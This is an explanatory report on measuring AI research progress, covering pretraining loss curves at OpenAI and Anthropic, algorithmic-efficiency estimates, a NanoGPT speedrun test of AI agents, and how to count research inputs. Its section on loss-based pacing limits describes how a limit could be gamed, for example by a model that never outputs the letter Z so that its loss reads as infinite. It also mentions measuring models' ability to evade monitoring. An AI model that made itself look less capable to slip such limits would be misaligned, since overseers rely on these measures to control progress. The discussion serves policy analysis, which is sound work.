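Even if the fall is real, it may not show that research sped up. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) attributes most of it to ordinary research that reached OpenAI's models late. According to gw, it was common knowledge that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a base model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around the time of the bend that Cotra and Denain found.

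gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed Spud by five or six months. The largest training runs take three to four months by outside estimates, so there was time for a few overlapping runs, each bigger than the last. In this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements its human researchers had accumulated, and then used computing power it already had. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat", without claiming that it is certainly what happened, and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out.

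Such a delay can closely resemble an acceleration. Suppose a lab's research could lower its models' loss by 0.05 every year, but failed training runs keep the improvements out of those models for two years.

| Year | Possible fall in loss | Fall in the lab's models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The fall in year 3 is close to the 0.156 a year that Cotra and Denain found, although the lab's research never sped up. In year 4, the pace drops back to normal. So if the loss of future base models keeps falling by 0.15 a year or more after OpenAI has used up its accumulated research and spare computing power, gw's explanation will no longer be enough to explain the decline.

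Raschka wants to see the same losses plotted against training compute. The plot would distinguish bigger training runs from better methods, since a model trained with more compute but the old methods should lie on the old scaling curve. It wouldn't distinguish gw's explanation from feedback by AI, because late improvements and AI-assisted ones would both put models below that curve.

A better test would show when the improvements were discovered. OpenAI could take its best training method from each quarter since 2024 and train a small model with each, using the same amount of compute. Failures in large runs would not affect the results. If the loss of these small models fell steadily through 2024 and 2025, research was progressing at a normal pace and was only applied late. If it began to fall faster in 2026, research itself sped up, though the test would miss improvements that help only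 large models. To attribute a speedup to AI, OpenAI would also need to show that AI had contributed more to the later improvements than to the earlier ones.

Without such data, gw's explanation is the safer starting point for the first part of the fall, because it relies on known events whose dates fit. It is weaker for the period after Spud, where gw infers the larger training runs from the time available. Both explanations may be partly right, since AI assistance could have sped up the later runs even if the earlier gains came from accumulated human work.

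### Anthropic's curve

Evidence from a second company could help, because OpenAI's failed training runs should not have affected its competitors. Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to a Chinese press report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the loss curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, and scored significantly higher on overall capability.

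Each company tests its models on its own code, so the two companies' losses are not directly comparable. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, explains that only the slopes can be compared. A lasting bend in Anthropic's curve in 2026 would suggest that OpenAI's earlier problems are not the full explanation. But the sharp drop at the end of Anthropic's curve comes from one model, and one unusually large training run could have produced it.

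机器之心 also reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10²⁶ operations, and often far less. Their gains therefore did not depend on enormous training runs. However, the statement covers only released models, so the November model may have used much more compute.

### Gains that loss misses

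Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, so two products can share a base model, or have equally good ones, and still differ greatly in ability. The table gives approximate losses and capability scores for four OpenAI models, as oaoage reports them from Kaplan's article.

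| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Epoch AI's public scores show a similar gap, with GPT-4o at 128.8 and o3 at 147.1. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

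Ivanov's analysis of open-weight models provides a broader estimate. He fitted a formula that predicts a reasoning model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date, using models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. Loss alone would therefore not have shown about half of the progress (52 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent). The share could differ for the leading closed models.

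An acceleration in capabilities can also fail to show up in pretraining loss at all. The ECI's trend steepened in 2024, mostly because OpenAI's models became much more capable, even though their pretraining loss hardly changed.

In 2026, by contrast, loss fell much faster without a matching acceleration in the ECI. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its ECI score was 10 points higher, and neither was a reasoning model. If the ECI always rose at that rate as loss fell, a fall of 0.156 a year would add roughly 56 points a year from pretraining alone, compared with 16.6 points a year in Epoch AI's trend for the best models.

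One pair of models is too little to establish how reductions in loss translate into benchmark gains, but the gap between the two is too wide to ignore. Further reductions in loss may bring smaller gains on benchmarks, or some of the fall in loss may be specific to OpenAI's code. Reinforcement learning may also take time to make full use of a better base model, in which case benchmark gains would speed up later. Nobody has a theory that settles which explanation is right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

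OpenAI's curve is therefore strong evidence that the company's pretraining improved unusually fast in 2026. It is weaker evidence that AI progress as a whole sped up by roughly a factor of seven, and by itself it does not show how much of the improvement came from AI.

### Using loss as a speed limit

Pachocki published the figures partly to support a proposal for pacing AI development, which means deliberately slowing it so that safety work can keep up. Developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. Since better models have lower losses, a limit on loss would set the lowest loss to which developers could train a base model.

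Kaplan also wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on pretraining loss. The first is that it doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, so models could keep improving under the limit. If Ivanov's estimate applied to the leading companies, a cap on pretraining would at most halve the speed of progress.

Developers could also manipulate the number. According to oaoage, Kaplan warns that changes to the training setup or the evaluation format can change it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter. Because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, a single such token in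 the test text would make the model's loss infinite, and the model would comply with any limit. An auditor would easily notice this trick, but it would be harder to judge a company that had switched to an unusual tokenizer or begun training its models to predict several tokens at once, since it might have good technical reasons.

This problem affects future measurements more than the existing curves. OpenAI trained most of its 13 models before anyone proposed a limit, when it had reason to make their losses as low as possible. Once a limit applies, a company has a reason to make its models look worse at prediction than they are, so a slowdown in the curve would be harder to trust.

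Kaplan's remaining objection is that if a limit stopped developers from improving their base models, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough to be turned into a superhuman AI researcher through further training alone, and that this researcher could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

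Developers could also keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues warn that these methods could leak to competitors, or allow very rapid progress once the limit was relaxed. That progress would resemble gw's account of OpenAI in 2026, with years of accumulated research reaching the models within a few months. They still support the proposal because even a temporary delay gives time for safety work. However, they would prefer a version that also restricts research into these methods.

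According to oaoage, Anthropic's alternative is to combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would also share data with OpenAI and other developers.

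## How much capability a unit of training compute buys

Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power. They cannot observe it directly, because better methods consist of many small changes to code and data. Instead, they measure how much capability has grown, subtract the part that extra training compute would explain, and attribute the rest to better methods.

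### Efficiency as a residual

Economists measure technological progress in the same way. A country's output grows when it has more workers and machines, or when it uses them better. Total factor productivity, or the Solow residual (after Robert Solow), is the growth left over after counting the workers and machines. Cunningham and colleagues explain that in the AI version, a scaling law predicts how capability would rise with training compute if methods never changed.

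According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose this year's best model performs as well as last year's methods would have with 15 times last year's compute. Extra compute accounts for a factor of 5, so better methods must account for the remaining factor of 3.

A residual also includes everything the researcher failed to count. If the developer actually used 7.5 times as much compute, including a long reinforcement learning run that outsiders didn't know about, then efficiency doubled rather than tripled. Total factor productivity has the same weakness. If a statistics office misses some of a country's machines, it attributes their output to better technology.

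Comparing two models with equal scores avoids the need for a scaling law. Aaron Scher does this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) with two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They came out about 7.5 months apart and their base versions had very similar scores, but the newer one took only about a tenth of the training compute. A year contains 1.6 periods of 7.5 months, so the yearly gain in efficiency is

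10^1.6 ≈ 40

One pair of models is not enough to establish a trend. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Treating this as a fivefold efficiency gain in one month and compounding it over a year would give 5^12, or a 244-million-fold gain. More plausibly, OpenAI already had more efficient methods than xAI when Grok 4 came out.

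### Why estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by about two-thirds each year. Later estimates use newer models and include some of the gains from post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining). Whitfill, Snodin and Becker produced one in 2025, and Ho and colleagues produced another in the paper behind the ECI.

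| Source | Gain per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3× | 1.5–64× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5× | 2–40× | Whole training process |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2–50× | Mostly pretraining |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | Whole training process |
| Scher | 16–60× | 2–200× | Catching up, 2023–2025 |

Epoch AI's tenfold figure is a best guess from the available evidence, not a calculation. Scher's range accompanies an overall expectation of 20-fold, which also takes other studies into account. Sources can also disagree on the size of an estimate and what it covers. Cunningham and colleagues list Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's estimate as 3.5-fold for the whole training process, while Epoch AI lists it as 3-fold and mostly pretraining.

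The figures are higher for newer models than for older ones, but this is not evidence that efficiency is growing faster, because the ranges overlap almost completely and the studies measure different things.

Scher measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability that someone has already reached. This is easier than reaching it first, because a stronger model can produce training data for a weaker one. An early example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capability of the model it learned from and needed 3 per cent of the compute. This reduction of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute that trained the original model. Developers at the frontier have no stronger model to learn from, so a catch-up rate doesn't measure how fast better methods are improving the best models.

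Reasoning models complicate the comparison further because they use more compute for each answer. Scher used every reasoning model's score at its highest effort, so recent models seem to need less training compute to reach a given score partly because they use more compute to answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B costs about as much per token as the older Qwen model, but its answers cost more because it writes many more tokens.

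The choice of models matters too. For each of 12 score levels, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them. The resulting rates ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16 and a subjectively weighted average of 57. At the level with the highest rate, the line starts with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. A critic objected that models like Grok 3 had used scale to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so these two models don't explain the high rates. However, the method always selects the lowest compute figure, so it favours models whose compute has been underestimated.

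Statistical models usually assume that all labs have equally good methods at any given time. If the labs with the most compute also have the best methods, the model attributes some of the methods' effect to compute and underestimates progress. If labs with less compute have better methods, it overestimates progress. Epoch AI reports that correcting for this could reduce the growth rate in the 2024 paper by as much as a factor of nine. For the sixfold estimate, Ho and colleagues worked out how capability rises with compute from only 12 Llama models.

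These studies depend above all on data about how much compute each model used, and companies have revealed little about this since 2024. Scher had to leave out OpenAI's o1 for this reason. The data are therefore worst for the years in which AI could have begun to speed up research.

### Methods that work better at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, one that better data on compute would not answer. They searched for the inventions behind the roughly 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had found. They started with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and changed one component at a time to see how much compute each improvement saved. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half.

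Together, the improvements, including the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient. The product of their separate gains was 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Including other papers' estimates for data, tokenizers and further changes brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

Most of the missing gain appeared when the researchers trained both types of network at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If this trend continued up to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which the researchers take as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the switch to transformers would have been worth a factor of 352. The researchers calculated another factor of 3.7 from the "Chinchilla" scaling law of 2022,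 which showed developers that they had been making models too large for the amount of data. The remaining improvements contributed 2.6:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

This is 2.1-fold a year. Measured in logarithms, the two changes whose value grows with scale account for 88 per cent of it.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that someone who compares each year's models with an old method sees a widening gap and may mistake it for a steady flow of new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern transformers that differ only in size. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, but they are always twice as efficient as a slightly simpler transformer, so the growth rate measured against that baseline is zero.

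The weak point is the extrapolation from small experiments to large training runs. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, about five orders of magnitude short of the training runs they are supposed to explain. The result also depends on how well the researchers tuned the LSTMs, and few others have tried to scale them up. But when the researchers raised or lowered the difference between the two scaling trends by 25 per cent, the transformer and Chinchilla changes still accounted for most of the gain.

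Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence conclusive against the usual formula, in which capability C is algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute T:

C = A × T

They contrast it with an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only as far as there is enough compute to use them:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose algorithms improve tenfold every year, and compute also grows tenfold a year until year 2, then stops growing.

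| Year | A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Up to year 2 the formulas give the same results, so nobody could tell them apart using data from a period of growing compute. After that, capability keeps rising tenfold a year under the usual formula but stops rising under the alternative, even though researchers are inventing better algorithms as fast as before. If the alternative were true, automated researchers with a fixed supply of training compute would soon run out of gains they could use.

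Cunningham and colleagues reply to this pessimistic reading that labs may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. A lab that expected its compute to stay constant would have had little reason to look for such methods and no way to test them. It might instead have searched for ways to get more out of small training runs, as academic researchers do now. The methods labs found while their compute was growing may therefore be a poor guide to what they could find with fixed compute.

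Some progress is clearly possible without more compute, but it seems to be slower. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10¹⁶ operations, better algorithms gave a gain of perhaps 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold they attribute to better hardware.

### Better data

Scale may not be the whole explanation. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but Epoch AI points out that the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of the improvement came from training data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter their text heavily and generate some of it with AI, tailoring it to the tasks they want models to do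 well.

Patel and Han paired model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and trained small models with the pairings, using up to 10¹⁹ operations each. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Going from the oldest design and data to the newest reduced it by a factor of only about 15, equivalent to a factor of 1.57 each year. This is much less than the factor of 44 obtained by multiplying the two separate gains.

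The result may not apply to frontier models. Patel and Han note that small models have little capacity to spare, so they benefit more from clean text than large ones do. They also suspect that the main value of better designs was to make very large training runs possible, which doesn't show up as a compute saving in small runs. The datasets were mostly selections from the same collection of web pages, so the gains from better selection have a limit.

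Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, doubts that better text explains so much of the gain. A modern copy of the smallest GPT-2 matches the original on a common benchmark with about a tenth as much training text. But OpenAI trained the original on a small dataset many times over, while the copy was trained mostly on unrepeated text and had a better balance between data and model size. Gundlach suspects that improving the text without adding more of it had the same effect as using only two to four times as much compute.

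If compute stopped growing, gains that depend on scale would run out, but developers could keep improving their data. Epoch AI thinks scale-dependent gains and better data both contributed, but that data better explains why models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data may also be easier for AI to produce than new architectures. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, observed that automated researchers could try many datasets and keep those that work.

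### Falling prices

Falling prices, which people often cite as a sign of algorithmic progress, reflect the cost of using a model, whereas algorithmic efficiency concerns the compute needed to train one. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That cost can fall because chips get cheaper, because competition forces companies to accept smaller profits, or because a company trains a small model to imitate a large one. None of these reduces the compute needed to train a better frontier model.

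*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of AI performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To estimate how much of this came from better algorithms, the researchers looked only at models with downloadable weights, whose prices depend less on the developer's profit margin, and divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining fall was about 3-fold a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that this is close to the 3-fold estimate for pretraining and to a 4-fold guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one figure is for running models and another is for training them. Price trends also vary greatly with the test. *The Price of Progress* cites prices falling 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold a year on another.

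### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a small public contest, avoids many of these difficulties. Participants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, always on the same eight chips and with text from the same source, so nobody can win by spending more on the final training run or finding better data. Every record comes with its full code. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the record time fell from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold improvement.

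Much of this was catching up, as METR (2026) found that the early records mostly came from techniques taken from elsewhere. From January 2025 on, when most of the ideas were original, training time fell by 57 per cent in about 15 months, so speed roughly doubled each year. Gundlach spreads the whole gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives about 1.6-fold a year. Gundlach also found that the techniques worked about equally well on larger models, so efficiency can improve without an increase in scale. But some of the techniques may be useful only in this contest, and the models are tiny by commercial standards.

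METR used the contest to compare AI agents with human researchers. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent does better than the humans only on smaller budgets. Two leading participants estimated that six of their records had taken about 140 hours of work and cut training time by 9.8 per cent in total. Using their estimate and an AI model's estimates for the other records, METR settled on 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent cut in training time, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

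METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, covering both the model's running costs and its experiments, to improve a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1 per cent, giving it an expenditure horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent, giving it a horizon of $3,300. The agents mostly adjusted settings, and the contest's maintainer judged that only 50 to 60 per cent of the speed-up came from changes worth keeping.

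The dollar figures depend heavily on the cost of human work. If people could achieve 1 per cent for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The measure also covers only agents working alone, so it excludes what they add when people direct them. But it counts the cost of experiments, which most tests of AI research ability leave out, and it shows whether an agent keeps finding improvements as the budget grows. If agents outperform people at every budget, the two curves will no longer cross and there will be no horizon to measure.

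Newer models do better on a related contest. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* tests improvements to the optimizer, the part of the training program that adjusts the model's weights. Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent of the gap to the target, and Anthropic's later Fable 5 closed 82 per cent. The rules differ from METR's, so these scores can't be converted into dollars. Still, METR's figures probably understate what agents could do by the end of 2026.

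## Counting what goes into AI research

METR could compare agents with people on the speedrun because it priced the work of both. An AI company's staff, experimental compute and research inference also come in different units, so comparing them with progress requires combining them into one quantity, research effort. Economists do this by averaging the inputs' growth rates, weighting each by its share of research spending.

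### Averaging the growth rates

The table describes one year at an invented lab.

| Input | Share of research spending | Growth in quantity | Doublings | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40% | 2× | 1 | +20% |
| Experimental compute | 50% | 4× | 2 | −40% |
| Research inference | 10% | 8× | 3 | −70% |

Weighted by spending, the average number of doublings is

0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.7

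Research effort therefore grew by a factor of 2^1.7, or about 3.2. The calculation uses doublings because growth compounds. A weighted average of the multiples themselves would give 3.6, which is too high. Cunningham and colleagues write the same rule in symbols:

g_R = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K

Here g is a logarithmic growth rate, S is a share of spending, and L, E and K stand for human researchers, experimental compute and research inference. If the shares change during the year, a common remedy is to average the shares from the start and end of the year.

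### Why spending shares can serve as weights

The correct weight for an input is its elasticity, or how strongly research effort responds when only that input changes. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can infer it from how a lab divides its spending among inputs, provided the lab spends its money well.

Suppose the invented lab has a budget of $100 million and gets as much research as it can for the money. An extra dollar must then add the same amount of research wherever the lab spends it. If a dollar spent on chips added more than a dollar spent on salaries, the lab could get more research without spending more by moving money from salaries to chips.

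Hiring 1 per cent more staff costs $0.4 million. Spread over all the inputs, that sum would buy 0.4 per cent more of each, and so add 0.4 per cent to research effort. An extra dollar adds the same amount of research effort whichever input it buys, so spending the whole sum on staff also adds 0.4 per cent. The elasticity of research effort with respect to staff is therefore 0.4, the same as staff's share of spending.

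This argument assumes that 1 per cent more of every input yields 1 per cent more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues consider the assumption harmless because research effort is an index with no natural unit. If doubling research effort produces less than twice as many discoveries, the shortfall appears in the next step, where effort turns into better algorithms.

The assumption that labs minimise their costs is more doubtful, because a lab may want more chips than its suppliers can deliver. Suppose that an extra dollar of computing power would add twice as much research as an extra dollar of salary, but the lab can't buy any more computing power. Computing then has an elasticity of 0.75, although it takes only 60 per cent of the budget. Using the elasticity as the weight instead of the budget share raises the growth of research effort in the example from 3.2-fold to 3.7-fold.

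Safety restrictions can have a similar effect. In August 2026, OpenAI limited its Astra-class models to more secure research environments. Within a week, the chips allocated to those models fell by 59.2 per cent in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. Total computing hardly changed, but researchers were presumably using part of it for second-choice experiments.

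Cunningham and colleagues argue that the shares are informative even when a lab doesn't minimise its costs, because they reflect what the lab believes each input is worth. That belief may be out of date for research inference, since coding agents improved so quickly in 2026 that labs had little time to learn how much to spend on them.

### From dollars to quantities

Total spending offers another route to the same figure. Spending is price times quantity, so

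growth in research effort = growth in R&D spending − growth in input prices

with all three as logarithmic rates. At the invented lab, spending on each input grew 2.4-fold. Staff, for example, doubled while pay rose by 20 per cent, and 2 × 1.2 = 2.4. The weighted average of the three prices fell by 26 per cent, to 0.74 of its earlier level, and 2.4 / 0.74 again gives 3.2.

Counting only dollars would have understated the growth in inputs and overstated the contribution of better research. Rising pay causes the opposite error. If the lab had doubled every salary and changed nothing else, its spending would have risen by 40 per cent without any additional research.

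Economists convert spending into quantities with a deflator, a price index that removes the effect of price changes. Cunningham and colleagues know of no existing index that suits AI research, because the price of computing falls fast while wages do not. A consumer price index would be far off for both computing and wages.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, relied partly on guesswork for their data on wages and computing prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which cover various years between 2014 and 2024. Some of the wages came from financial statements, and the rest came from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. To estimate computing prices, they guessed which chips each company was using, then divided the rental price of a chip by the number of operations it can perform in an hour.

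A price per operation may not suit both kinds of computing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. A lab's research inference could therefore be growing much faster than the number of operations it can run.

Prices can also rise. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the third-quarter total includes $5.0 billion for compute under short-term commitments, which the company says costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. It also includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for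 a donation programme, which did not fund research.

Anthropic's statement doesn't give the size of the premium. If it was 50 per cent, the $5.0 billion bought only as much computing as $3.3 billion would have bought under long contracts. The other $1.7 billion would count as input growth in any series not adjusted for the price of computing.

### Staff and computing power

Public data allow a rough estimate of how fast research effort grew before agents did much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. They also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of developing models.

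These figures imply that research effort grew between 2.8- and 3.2-fold a year, with staff weighted at one third and computing at two thirds. The weights hardly matter, because the inputs grew at similar rates. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use threefold annual growth without knowing the true shares.

Both series are imperfect measures of research inputs. Whitfill and Wu point out that headcounts include sales and operations staff, so they match growth in the number of researchers only if researchers remain a constant share of employees. The chip figure covers the whole world, and Epoch AI concludes that frontier labs probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. The labs' supply could therefore grow faster or slower than the total.

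Company spending is a closer measure of what goes into AI research. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic then spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and estimates that such spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

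These totals include the computing power used to serve customers. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, so customers probably used much of the added capacity, and research compute may have grown more slowly than the total. The company has signed commitments worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, but these will add to research inputs only as the chips come into use.

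### How much of the computing goes to experiments

The final training runs that produce released models take only a small part of R&D compute. Epoch AI estimated the share for OpenAI in 2024 by comparing press reports of the company's total compute costs with its own estimate of the cost of training the models OpenAI released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. It estimated that final training runs accounted for some $500 million of about $5 billion in R&D compute spending. The other 90 per cent paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

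Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute costs when they went public.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the Chinese companies, the total comes from the filings, but the cost of the final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu divided the number of operations used in training by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplied the result by the hourly rental price. A run of 10²⁴ operations on H800 chips working at 25 per cent of their maximum speed would take about 1.1 million chip-hours and cost $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Within the ranges they consider likely for speed and price, the same run could cost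 from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

MiniMax's share also depends heavily on its video models. Without them it would be about 12 per cent, close to the other two companies' shares. Because chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run, experiments account for a smaller share of operations than of money spent.

Estimates of how compute is split between research and training still differ widely. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute for every lab and every year, based on a press report about OpenAI. The figures in the table imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on its final runs. Much of the gap is probably due to labels, since trial runs may count as training in one source and as research in the other. Epoch AI notes, for example, that one set of figures for OpenAI's 2024 spending lists $3 billion of "compute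 to train models" and $1 billion of "research compute amortization" but doesn't make clear what each includes.

Researchers also have to choose a unit for experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu measured it first in operations, and then in the number of experiments a lab could run at nearly the full size of its latest model. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If experimental compute grows 3.3-fold a year while the largest training runs grow fivefold, then after a year a lab can perform 3.3 times as many operations but run about a third fewer full-size experiments.

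It also changed their main result, on how easily labs substitute computing for staff. When computing was counted in operations, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a 2.6 per cent rise in computing per employee, but when it was counted in full-size experiments, the response was about zero. The data can't show which estimate is right, because there were only 27 observations and the assumed ratio of research to training compute keeps the number of full-size experiments constant. This matters for measurement because the ease of substitution determines how the spending shares shift as computing gets cheaper, and so whether one year's weights can be used for another.

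### The growth of research inference

Research inference is the fastest-growing input and the least documented. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted in Cunningham et al.). The amount of compute used for coding inference must have grown even more if total research compute was also rising. If research compute was tripling every year, for example, it would have grown 1.7-fold in those six months, and coding inference about 170-fold.

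The effect on research effort depends on coding inference's starting share of research spending, which OpenAI did not give. That share can't have been above 1 per cent, because it grew 100-fold and no share can exceed 100 per cent. If it rose from 0.01 to 1 per cent, and we weight the growth in coding inference by the average of the two shares, 170-fold growth in half a year would add only about 3 per cent to research effort. If it rose from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the same growth would add about 30 per cent.

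Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out of their threefold estimate. They think the spending share is probably still low, and the estimate of algorithmic progress they use for comparison dates from 2024. But the omission seems harder to defend after OpenAI's September 2026 report. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, or over $150,000 across 250 working days. The person at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day, or over $1.75 million. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but these sums are no longer negligible compared with a salary.

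### Whether AI labour is an input

Suppose a lab keeps its human staff and experimental compute constant for three years while AI systems take on more and more of the research. Suppose also that 100 units of research effort always produce two doublings of algorithmic efficiency a year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort from people and experimental compute | 100 | 100 | 100 |
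| Effort from AI labour | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Doublings of algorithmic efficiency | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Doublings per 100 units, AI labour counted | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Doublings per 100 units, AI labour not counted | 2 | 4 | 8 |

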